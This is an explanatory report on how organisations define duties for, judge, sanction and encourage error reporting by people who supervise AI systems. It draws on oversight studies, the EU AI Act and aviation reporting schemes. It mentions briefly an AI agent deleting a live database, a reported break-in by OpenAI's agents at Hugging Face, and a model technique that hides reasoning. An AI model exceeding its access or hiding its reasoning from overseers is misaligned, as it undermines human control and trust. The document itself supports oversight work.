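# Accountability and graduated sanctions for people who supervise AI systems

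## What overseers do and what holding them to account means

An overseer is a person whose job includes monitoring an AI system, reviewing its output or actions, and intervening or stopping it. The developer is the organisation that builds the system (the EU's AI Act says "provider"), and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work and assigns the overseers. One company can be both. An AI incident is an event in which a system's behaviour or output causes harm or unauthorised effects, or nearly does. Some incidents follow from an overseer's mistake, such as approving a command without reading it. Holding an overseer to account means establishing what their duty was, what they did, and what consequences, if any, they should face.

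Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. On their account, an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Overseers can intervene only if they have enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. An overseer who lacks either is responsible for harm they have no means of preventing.

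Sources define "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose reserving the word for governance and review after the fact, and using "control" for whatever prevents failures before or during operation. By that definition, someone who clicks "approve" is exercising control. The AI Act puts all of this under "human oversight". According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the Act's current text, providers must build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring the system to a safe halt.

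### Reviewers, monitors and signatories

A reviewer approves or rejects single outputs or actions before they take effect. For example, a programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI system for writing and running code, answers a prompt before the system runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

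Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. Still, the fall over a session matters for accountability because it suggests that a reviewer's vigilance depends partly on how many prompts the organisation shows them. If about six in seven people miss a planted danger, one reviewer's miss is weak evidence about that reviewer. People do push back when they have something to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

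A monitor watches a running system and answers its alerts. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, uses a smart insulin pump as a teaching example in its guide to human oversight. Medical and technical staff follow the patient's readings online and handle alerts that the pump or the patient raises. The pump also needs a reviewer, a doctor who must validate each proposed dose before the patient takes it. One doctor could hold both jobs, so anyone who complains that she "failed to oversee the pump" has to specify which job she failed at. Some monitors look for slower changes. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in how well the system performs.

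Monitors are most vulnerable to failures that trigger no alert, which they will miss if they assume that no alert means no problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often cannot detect when they are operating outside the conditions they were built for. Its example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

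A signatory is a professional who puts their name to work that an AI system drafted. For example, a radiologist might receive an AI-generated report on a patient's scan, correct its errors and sign it. The signature makes the report the radiologist's own professional statement, so they can lose their licence as well as their job if the report is wrong. It is often unclear how much checking a signature implies, so it helps if the organisation settles this before anything goes wrong.

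### Four senses of "responsible"

When people say an overseer "was responsible", they may mean that she caused the harm, that she deserves blame for it, that she owes compensation or faces prosecution, or that her employer or licensing body may discipline her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions for the first three, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

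Porter and colleagues judge causation by what lawyers call the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only or main cause, and failing to act can count. By this test, the overseer who did not press stop, the engineers who trained the model and the manager who set the workload may all have caused the same incident. NHS England, which runs the English health service, advises incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether because it sounds like an accusation. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, since causing something is only one condition of deserving blame for it.

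For blame, they also require that the person could in practice have chosen otherwise, was not acting in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Meeting these conditions only makes the act the person's own, so that others may fairly ask for reasons. Resentment and punishment become appropriate when the person has also fallen short of a duty, or of the care others may generally expect.

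Legal liability has separate tests. Crimes generally require a prohibited act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, the basis of many civil claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States, requires a duty of care, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that someone can also be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The usual case is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which maps the responses to roughly 1,060 AI incidents, found compensation of any kind in only 65 of them, and AI corporations provided it in 53.

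The remaining sense that Porter and colleagues list is role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a job. An employer or licensing body may discipline someone who breaches those duties. Porter and colleagues do not list discipline as a separate sense, but it needs separate treatment because, unlike civil and criminal liability as they describe them, it does not require that harm has occurred. An employer can discipline someone for skipping a check even if the AI system was right.

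An invented case shows how a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A city benefits office uses an AI system that proposes decisions, and Ruth approves them. The system misreads a payslip and proposes to stop a family's payments. Ruth can see the proposal and a confidence score, but not the payslip, because her manager closed that database to reviewers to speed up their work. She approves the proposal, and the family falls behind on its rent. Ruth is a cause of the harm, since the decision needed her approval. But she hardly deserves blame, because she could not have seen the mistake, and any claim for compensation should be made against the city, which denied her access to the payslip.

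Colin, at the next desk, still has access to the payslips, and he has written instructions to open every one. He approves forty proposals without opening any payslips, and all forty turn out to be correct. He has harmed nobody and owes nobody money, but he is the one who has to explain his conduct to his employer.

### Sanctions, repair and honest error

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the conduct. For an overseer, the steps might run from a private warning through suspension to removal from the role. The phrase comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises her 1990 work as finding that institutions with sanctions of differing severity were more likely to manage such resources well. This makes graduated sanctions a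 reasonable starting point for a workplace, but it proves nothing about overseers, because an employee facing a manager is in a different position from a member of a community that shares a resource.

A remedial measure is a corrective step, such as retraining or a period of supervised work, that the organisation does not intend as punishment. That intention may not be obvious to the person subject to it, particularly if supervised work reduces their pay or standing. Reinstatement means returning a suspended or removed person to the oversight role, usually with conditions.

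Just culture is a policy of punishing reckless or deliberate conduct but not honest error. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), an aviation law, defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". The UK kept this definition after leaving the EU. The protection depends on what a person's training equipped them to do, so an employer that trained its overseers badly has less to punish them for. The definition does not settle how to treat a trained person who is careless but not grossly negligent.

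Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. Expertise does not remove it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS adds that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signed it. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency, but overseers who know about the bias can still be affected by it.

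Automation bias complicates decisions about penalties because it looks like negligence from outside, but ordinary competent people also show it when a system is usually right. AESIA recommends testing for it with a "forced error" mode, which produces intentionally wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether users catch them.

### What punishment does to the people who watch

Punishment may make overseers more careful, since a reviewer who expects consequences for missing an error would read the fortieth prompt more slowly. It is less clear how well this works for repetitive approvals. Most of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through even though they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They faced no penalty, so their results don't settle whether punishment would help.

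Punishment may also teach people to hide errors. Aviation regulators worry about this because safety events generally come to light only if the personnel involved report them, as Luxembourg's Directorate of Civil Aviation explains in *Just Culture*. Just culture protects reporters so that they keep reporting. The same applies to AI oversight wherever a near miss leaves no record that anyone else will read. An approval log may show that Colin clicked forty times in two minutes, but not that Ruth had a bad feeling about a proposal and let it go.

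According to the EDPS, operators may also decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, especially if the system later proves right. If an organisation questions every mistaken override but never questions a routine approval, its overseers will favour approval. Sanctions have to cover both mistaken overrides and mistaken approvals, or they will push overseers towards whichever error is safer for them personally.

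The person nearest to the machine may absorb the blame for its design. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse whose job has become catching a medical chatbot's errors and who takes the blame for missing one. Official guidance can unintentionally encourage this. One passage of AESIA's guide places final responsibility for an AI system's actions on the people at the provider and at the organisation using it. Another, on automation bias, describes final responsibility as inherent to the people who interact with the system. A manager looking for someone to blame could quote only the second passage.

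### The order of the work

An organisation that wants to handle this fairly starts before any incident, by writing down what each overseer must do and giving them the time, access and authority to do it. It also needs a way for people to report errors and near misses, and protection for those who do. After an incident, investigators reconstruct what the overseer could have known and done at the time, before anyone classifies the conduct as honest error, carelessness, recklessness or intent. The organisation then divides responsibility among the overseer, the managers and the companies involved. After that, it can choose a sanction, a remedial measure or neither, and decide on what terms the person returns to the role. This order matters because a manager who picks the penalty first tends to choose a classification that justifies it.

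### Whether a sanctions ladder for AI overseers exists

A limited search, with one pass over the web and one over research papers, found no set of graduated sanctions that an AI developer or regulator has published specifically for overseers. The search did not cover developers' own staff policies or news reports, so one may exist.

The nearest thing to graduated sanctions for overseers comes from British public administration. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compares UK and EU documents on AI in public services, reports that staff of the Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's benefits ministry, can face disciplinary action for breaching particular duties. An incorrect AI output does not by itself bring a penalty. In the invented benefits office, such a rule would apply to Colin but not Ruth, which seems right. However, disciplinary action is a single consequence, with no published steps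 between a first lapse and dismissal. UK transparency records also name an accountable role rather than an individual, so someone still has to work out who held the role when the lapse occurred.

EU law mostly acts on organisations and systems rather than on individual overseers. It provides for fines, lets each member state decide how far they apply to its own public authorities, and requires deployers to suspend use of a system under specified risk conditions. AESIA's guide covers training, interfaces and forced-error tests for overseers but sets out no sanctions for them.

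In practice, employers seem to improvise sanctions. *What Comes After Harm?* found punitive consequences in 114 of its incidents, or 10.75%, many of them against corporations for unlawful uses of AI. Its example of a punished individual is the editor-in-chief of *Die Aktuelle*, a German magazine, who lost her job after publishing an AI-generated fake interview. Her role was closest to a signatory's, since she was answerable for what the magazine published. Such dismissals typically follow no consistent standard and happen without public oversight, so an overseer in a similar position has little way of knowing in advance whether a first mistake will lead to a warning or dismissal.

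## Defining the overseer's duty before an incident

An overseer can know in advance what will count as a lapse only if the organisation has written down what the job requires. The requirements must also be achievable, because it is fair to blame someone for breaching a duty only if they could have performed it. If a manager told Ruth, the benefits reviewer who cannot open payslips, to "verify every proposal fully", she would be easier to blame but no better able to check anything. The organisation should therefore write the duty and test whether people can meet it before an incident, when there is no particular person to protect or punish.

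### Four conditions as questions for the employer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers reliably reduce risk only when they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its consequences. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it. They also need the self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

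Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the paper's test for moral responsibility, so an employer has two reasons to secure them. Ruth's lack of epistemic access excuses her from blame and also left the city without a working safeguard. Bad intentions, however, do not excuse an overseer. A reviewer who approves harmful proposals out of spite is useless as a safeguard but fully responsible.

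Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't test it experimentally. They deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions system require different amounts. The employer has to set the amount for each job by answering some questions in writing.

The written duty should specify what the overseer may stop or change, naming each control, the permission it needs and its effect, and someone should test each control. The paper warns about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's input by default. An option with serious consequences still counts as a real one. But an overseer who knows that halting the system will cancel a day's hospital appointments will hesitate, so the duty should also make clear that the organisation takes responsibility for the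 consequences of a stop made in good faith.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing the relevant part, and interpreting it correctly. Ruth did not have the payslip when she decided. A second reviewer might have it but miss the crucial line on page nine, and a third might read the line without knowing that the system often confuses gross and net pay. Better access would help Ruth, a better layout would help the second reviewer, and training would help the third.

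In training, warning an overseer that a system can fail is a poor substitute for practice with its errors, judging by an experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right. On six events that the aid failed to announce, students using it missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six others, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

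Students with the aid still performed better overall, so such aids are worth keeping. But a training record showing only that an overseer has read about automation bias is weak evidence that she could resist it. The record should list the kinds of error she has practised catching. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who meet a system's errors in training become better at spotting them later.

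A definition of the overseer's duty should account for how much time she has and her state by the end of a shift. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, so the overseer loses self-control through no fault of her own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure strengthened the influence of the system's advice on final judgments. More experienced participants relied on the advice less, though the paper cautions that they may also ignore correct advice.

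Finally, an employer shapes its overseers' intentions through what it rewards. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a reason not to check closely whether the shortlist is fair. Any productivity target should appear in the same document as the duty, so that anyone can see whether the two conflict.

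### What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act addresses part of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to let overseers understand a system, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, override it and halt it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the exact measures depend on the case. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list mentions the system's output but not its input. That omission matters in Ruth's office, where the system misread a payslip.

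Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties doesn't match how automation bias arises. The Act explicitly makes only the developer responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and the working environment. They read Article 26 as giving deployers a share of the awareness duty as well, an interpretation they call plausible but which no court has yet had to decide. They also worry that developers will treat their own duty as a matter of adding a notice to the manual, which is in effect the warning Skitka's students received.

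Neither article sets a penalty for an individual overseer or a standard of care for her to meet. A deployer that wants to discipline an overseer therefore has to rely on its own rules and on employment law. Article 26 helps the overseer more than the deployer, because a deployer that gave her no authority to reject an output failed in its own duty before she made any mistake.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to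 Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development. Until the oversight duties apply, what an overseer in the EU is required to do will depend mainly on the written rules her employer chooses to adopt.

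### Choices that are not really choices

An interface can remove an overseer's power while leaving her nominally in charge. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects how responsible people feel. They had 274 participants each watch ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Partway through each flight, the drone met a critical situation, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

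One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one available. It never greyed out the correct action in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every available action led to a crash, so that each participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

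Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they knew less about what happened and played less of a role in causing it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options, and ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The single-option group made the best and fastest decisions in the first nine rounds, while narrowing the choice from six options to four or two did not improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But performance in this experiment improved only when participants had no meaningful choice, so the researchers question whether the law should require a human in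 such a role at all.

Nobody could have prevented the crash in the tenth round, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues no participant was responsible for it, however many options they had. Participants with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with fewer. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they appeared to have, so an investigator should not treat an overseer's feelings of guilt as evidence that she was at fault, or their absence as evidence that she was not.

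The experiment provides only limited evidence about blame because the participants were online recruits, not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. Participants also answered questions about how much blame and punishment they deserved, but the paper does not report their answers. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that managers may also misjudge responsibility. When an intelligent system is far more capable than a human, they may overestimate the user's contribution, and so may hold users responsible for bad outcomes even when those users were right to trust the system. If neither the overseer's feelings nor the manager's impression is reliable, the organisation needs a more definite standard for judging the overseer's conduct.

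### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can judge an overseer by how they made a decision (process accountability) or by how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). In the benefits office, Colin approved forty proposals without opening a payslip, so he would be judged badly on process even though his record on outcomes is perfect. Ruth would be judged well on process but badly on outcomes, because one of her cases left a family in rent arrears.

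When a system is usually right, outcomes are weak evidence about any one overseer, because a careless reviewer can go months without a bad result. There is still a serious case for judging overseers by outcomes. Affected families care about them, and an overseer who answers for results can adapt when the system starts to fail in a way the checklist does not cover. Process is also easier to fake, since a payroll reviewer could open every payslip for one second.

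Sometimes people cannot agree on what the right outcome was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer sees a sign of unfairness when any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. An overseer might still reasonably judge that process fair, because the difference is one person. If her employer punishes her for "missed unfairness", she has no fixed standard to work to.

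Experiments on this have mostly compared people who were accountable with people who were not, rather than comparing the two kinds of accountability. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found benefits among people who perceived themselves as accountable. Wilkins's thesis on accountability in work with automation lists a later experiment by the same team (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) among the studies in which accountability improved performance.

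The result was different for professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with digital cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation gave them chances to make mistakes. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who reported an internalised sense of accountability performed better, but this may be only because careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

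The contrast may exist because pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's extra demand added little. If so, telling a radiologist that she is accountable may achieve less than telling a temporary worker who approves prompts the same thing. Neither result shows that a threat of punishment would help, because having to explain a decision is different from facing a penalty for it.

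Newer work with AI adds little so far. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources together with an AI agent and led half of them to expect that they would have to justify their decision strategy. According to the title, this process accountability increased sharing, but sharing resources with an agent is a different task from catching its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

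Accountability can also encourage mistakes. The EDPS warned that overseers who fear questions about an override may let a bad output stand. Penalties for wrong approvals carry the opposite risk, that overseers will reject good outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of decisions and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were less credulous, but they did not seem readier to accept good advice. An employer that penalises only wrong approvals would encourage overseers to reject correct advice, a mistake people already tend to make.

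Process is a better basis than outcomes for judging individual overseers, because they control the process but often not the outcome. This argument rests more on fairness than on experimental evidence. Outcomes are still useful for deciding which cases to examine, and a whole team's error rate is some evidence of how well its manager designed the work. To make the process harder to fake, the organisation can ask for a small piece of work that depends on having done the check. For example, a reviewer might type in the net pay from the payslip before she sees the system's figure. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, although people then like the system less.

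### Can one person read 400 proposals in a shift?

Suppose the city reopens the payslip database, and Ruth's manager tells each reviewer to read every proposal fully. Each reviewer has 400 proposals to approve in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each one without breaks.

Whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the mix of cases, so the manager should time some trained reviewers working carefully. Suppose 320 of the 400 proposals renew a payment at the same rate and take 30 seconds each, 60 change the amount and take two minutes each, and 20 stop a payment and take ten minutes each. That adds up to exactly eight hours, an average of 72 seconds per proposal, so a reviewer who takes an hour of breaks is an hour short. If she spends 72 seconds on every proposal, the proposals to stop a payment, which could leave a family unable to pay its rent, get about an eighth of the time they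 need.

If one proposal in twenty needs five extra minutes to query or reject, the average review time rises to 87 seconds, and a reviewer with seven working hours can handle 289 proposals, not 400. A manager who still expects 400 has made the instruction impossible to follow.

Even 289 is an upper limit, because it was calculated as if the last proposal gets as much attention as the first. Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted dangers as a session went on. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took more work. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a five-minute form, the office should expect too few rejections.

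The manager can use seeded tests, which are known problems planted in normal work, to check whether reviewers can meet the duty. A trial should cover whole shifts, and nobody should face consequences for the results. If most trained reviewers miss the planted errors in the last two hours of a shift, the duty as written is beyond them, and the office should change it before holding anyone to it. The results are also worth keeping for the substitution test, which is used to judge whether a comparably trained peer would have done the same.

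If the duty fails the trial, the office can hire more reviewers, send each one fewer proposals, or narrow the duty. For example, a reviewer could read all 80 proposals that change or stop a payment, which takes five hours and twenty minutes, and a random 100 of the renewals, which takes another fifty minutes. That leaves fifty minutes of a seven-hour working day for about nine queries and rejections. The office has then chosen the risk of leaving the other 220 renewals unread, and it should say so in writing so that nobody later blames a reviewer for a renewal she never saw.

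Reviewers may prefer a narrower duty than checking every output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the AI's grades on two sets of 41 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

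The time allowance also determines what can be proved from the approval log. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check decision time stamps for signs of inattention, although one decision will rarely prove automation bias. Under the narrowed duty, a run of three-second approvals on proposals to stop payments would be good evidence that a reviewer skipped her checks, but under the quota of 400 it might show only that she was trying to finish.

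### A model duty statement

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting each overseer's authority, monitoring duties, thresholds for acting and routes for passing on problems. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A duty statement should therefore name one person for each task. The statement below is for a reviewer in the invented benefits office. Its numbers come from the example above or are placeholders, and a real office would replace them with its own.

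1. You review the benefits system's proposals before they take effect. You are the only reviewer for the proposals in your queue. The service manager, not you, monitors the system's overall error rate.
2. You read every proposal that would change or stop a payment, and 100 renewals that the office picks at random. For each one you open the payslip and enter the net pay before the system shows you its own figure. You do not answer for renewals outside your sample.
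3. You can see the payslip, the rule that the system applied and the reason for its proposal. If any of these is missing, send the proposal back. We count it as finished work.
4. Your limit is 180 proposals in a shift, with an hour of breaks. If more arrive, stop at 180 and tell the duty manager, who decides what happens to the rest.
5. You may reject any proposal without asking anyone. If you see the same error three times in a shift, you may pause all proposals of that type. Only the service manager can restart them, and must give you a written reason.
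6. Before you start, you practise on past cases that include the system's known errors, and you practise again after each major update. Until you have done so, you may refuse the cases affected.
7. We judge whether you carried out these checks, and we look at approvals as well as rejections. A wrong result leads us to examine the case but is not in itself a breach. Neither is a pause that you ordered in good faith and that proved unnecessary.
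8. If something worries you that this statement does not cover, tell the duty manager, who then has to decide what to do about it.
9. Your manager signs this statement too, and by signing confirms that you have the access, time and training it describes. If the office withdraws any of them, the duties that depend on it lapse until the office restores it.

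## Getting errors reported

Under the model duty statement, a reviewer should speak up when something worries her, but her report could become the main evidence against her. Many oversight errors leave no other evidence. Ruth might realise on the bus home that she copied the net pay from the wrong month's payslip. If the family doesn't complain and no auditor picks that case, the office will learn of the mistake only if she reports it.

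Unreported errors also make sanctions unfair. Suppose Ruth reports her mistake and Colin keeps quiet about a worse one. An office that punishes every error it knows about will punish Ruth and leave Colin alone, and the rest of the team will learn not to report their mistakes.

### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has dealt with this problem since 1975 by having a different agency collect the reports. NASA, the space agency, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has no power to penalise pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. For a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude by mistake, they work like this:

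1. She sends NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she learned of it or should have.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In both cases the names stay in.
3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries her name, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes whatever could identify her or anyone else in the report.
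4. NASA passes urgent hazards to the FAA without names, and publishes its findings periodically.
5. The FAA may still learn of the violation from another source, such as a radar record. It can then open a case and formally find that she broke a rule. If she proves that she reported in time and meets the other conditions, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her certificate.

The waiver in step 5 covers only inadvertent violations. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence. A pilot is also ineligible if she was found in violation in an FAA enforcement action within the previous five years.

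Confidentiality covers more cases than the waiver. The FAA will not use a NASA report in any enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, so even a pilot who broke a rule on purpose can usually report it without giving the FAA evidence against her. The FAA can still penalize her if it finds out some other way.

The five-year condition makes the scheme a mild form of graduated sanction. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot who goes unpunished for her first mistake may still lose her protection against a penalty for the next one.

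The FAA justifies the waiver by treating a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude". That seems generous, since a pilot who suspects that a controller saw her mistake has a self-interested reason to file. But the regulator learns about the hazard whatever her motive. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot.

An AI deployer would have to adapt this. In an office with six reviewers, removing Ruth's name from a report achieves little if the details of the case identify her. Several city offices could share one outside recipient, which would combine their reports before passing anything back. Excluding deliberate conduct is also a problem. Colin chose not to open the payslips, so he would not qualify for a waiver, but he may be the person best able to explain that the daily quota led half the team to do the same. The office should therefore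 keep his report out of any case against him, even if it can still discipline him based on the log.

### Blameless post-mortems

Software companies have a different practice, the blameless post-mortem. A post-mortem is a written account of a failure, such as an outage, covering what happened, how people responded and what should change. In a blameless one, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described how engineers give a detailed account of what they did, saw and expected to happen, without fear of punishment for it.

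This protects candour but not anonymity, since colleagues usually know who typed the command and the company wants them to read the account. The NASA system hides the reporter's identity but collects less detail, because nobody can call the reporter with further questions once NASA has returned the identification strip.

A post-mortem also normally begins after somebody notices a failure. It would suit a case where an AI agent deleted a live database after a reviewer approved the command, but it would not uncover Ruth's misread payslip, because nothing visibly broke. The protection is also only an employer's promise. It doesn't bind a court, a regulator or the next head of department, and its value depends on the company's record of keeping it.

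Assuming good faith helps people talk, but it is a poor basis for discipline because it treats Colin and Ruth alike. If an organisation needs to decide whether someone was reckless, it should run a separate inquiry that gathers its own evidence. If it uses the post-mortem against its author, people will probably stop writing candid ones.

### Does protection increase reporting?

The largest before-and-after increase in reporting comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection cannot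 explain the whole increase, and there was no comparison group.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their manager's leadership more highly had more recorded medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss their mistakes. This fits the idea that fear suppresses reports, but the study was small and observational, so other differences between the units might explain the result.

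Lack of feedback may discourage people from reporting errors more than fear does. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in Australian hospitals. Both groups named lack of feedback as a barrier more often than any other (57.7% of doctors and 61.8% of nurses). Near misses were among the incidents staff were least likely to report. An office that promises supervisors immunity but never tells them what it did about their reports may still stop hearing from them.

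All of this evidence comes from aviation and medicine, but a deployer can collect its own by auditing approved proposals and measuring the share of errors that reviewers had already reported. A count of reports alone could rise because reviewers were making more mistakes. Suppose an audit of 500 approved proposals finds 20 wrong ones, three of which reviewers had already reported. The reporting rate is 15%. If the office then introduces protection for reviewers who report errors, and the next audit of 500 finds 20 errors, eight of them already reported, the reporting rate has risen to 40% while the error rate has stayed the same. Introducing the protection in one team a few months before the others would provide a comparison group.

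### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety, and two had helped investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were researchers rather than overseers, but the dispute is partly about whom an employee may talk to about a safety problem, which matters just as much to overseers.

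The fullest account of the events is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. In the summer, Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should not build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation.

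Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

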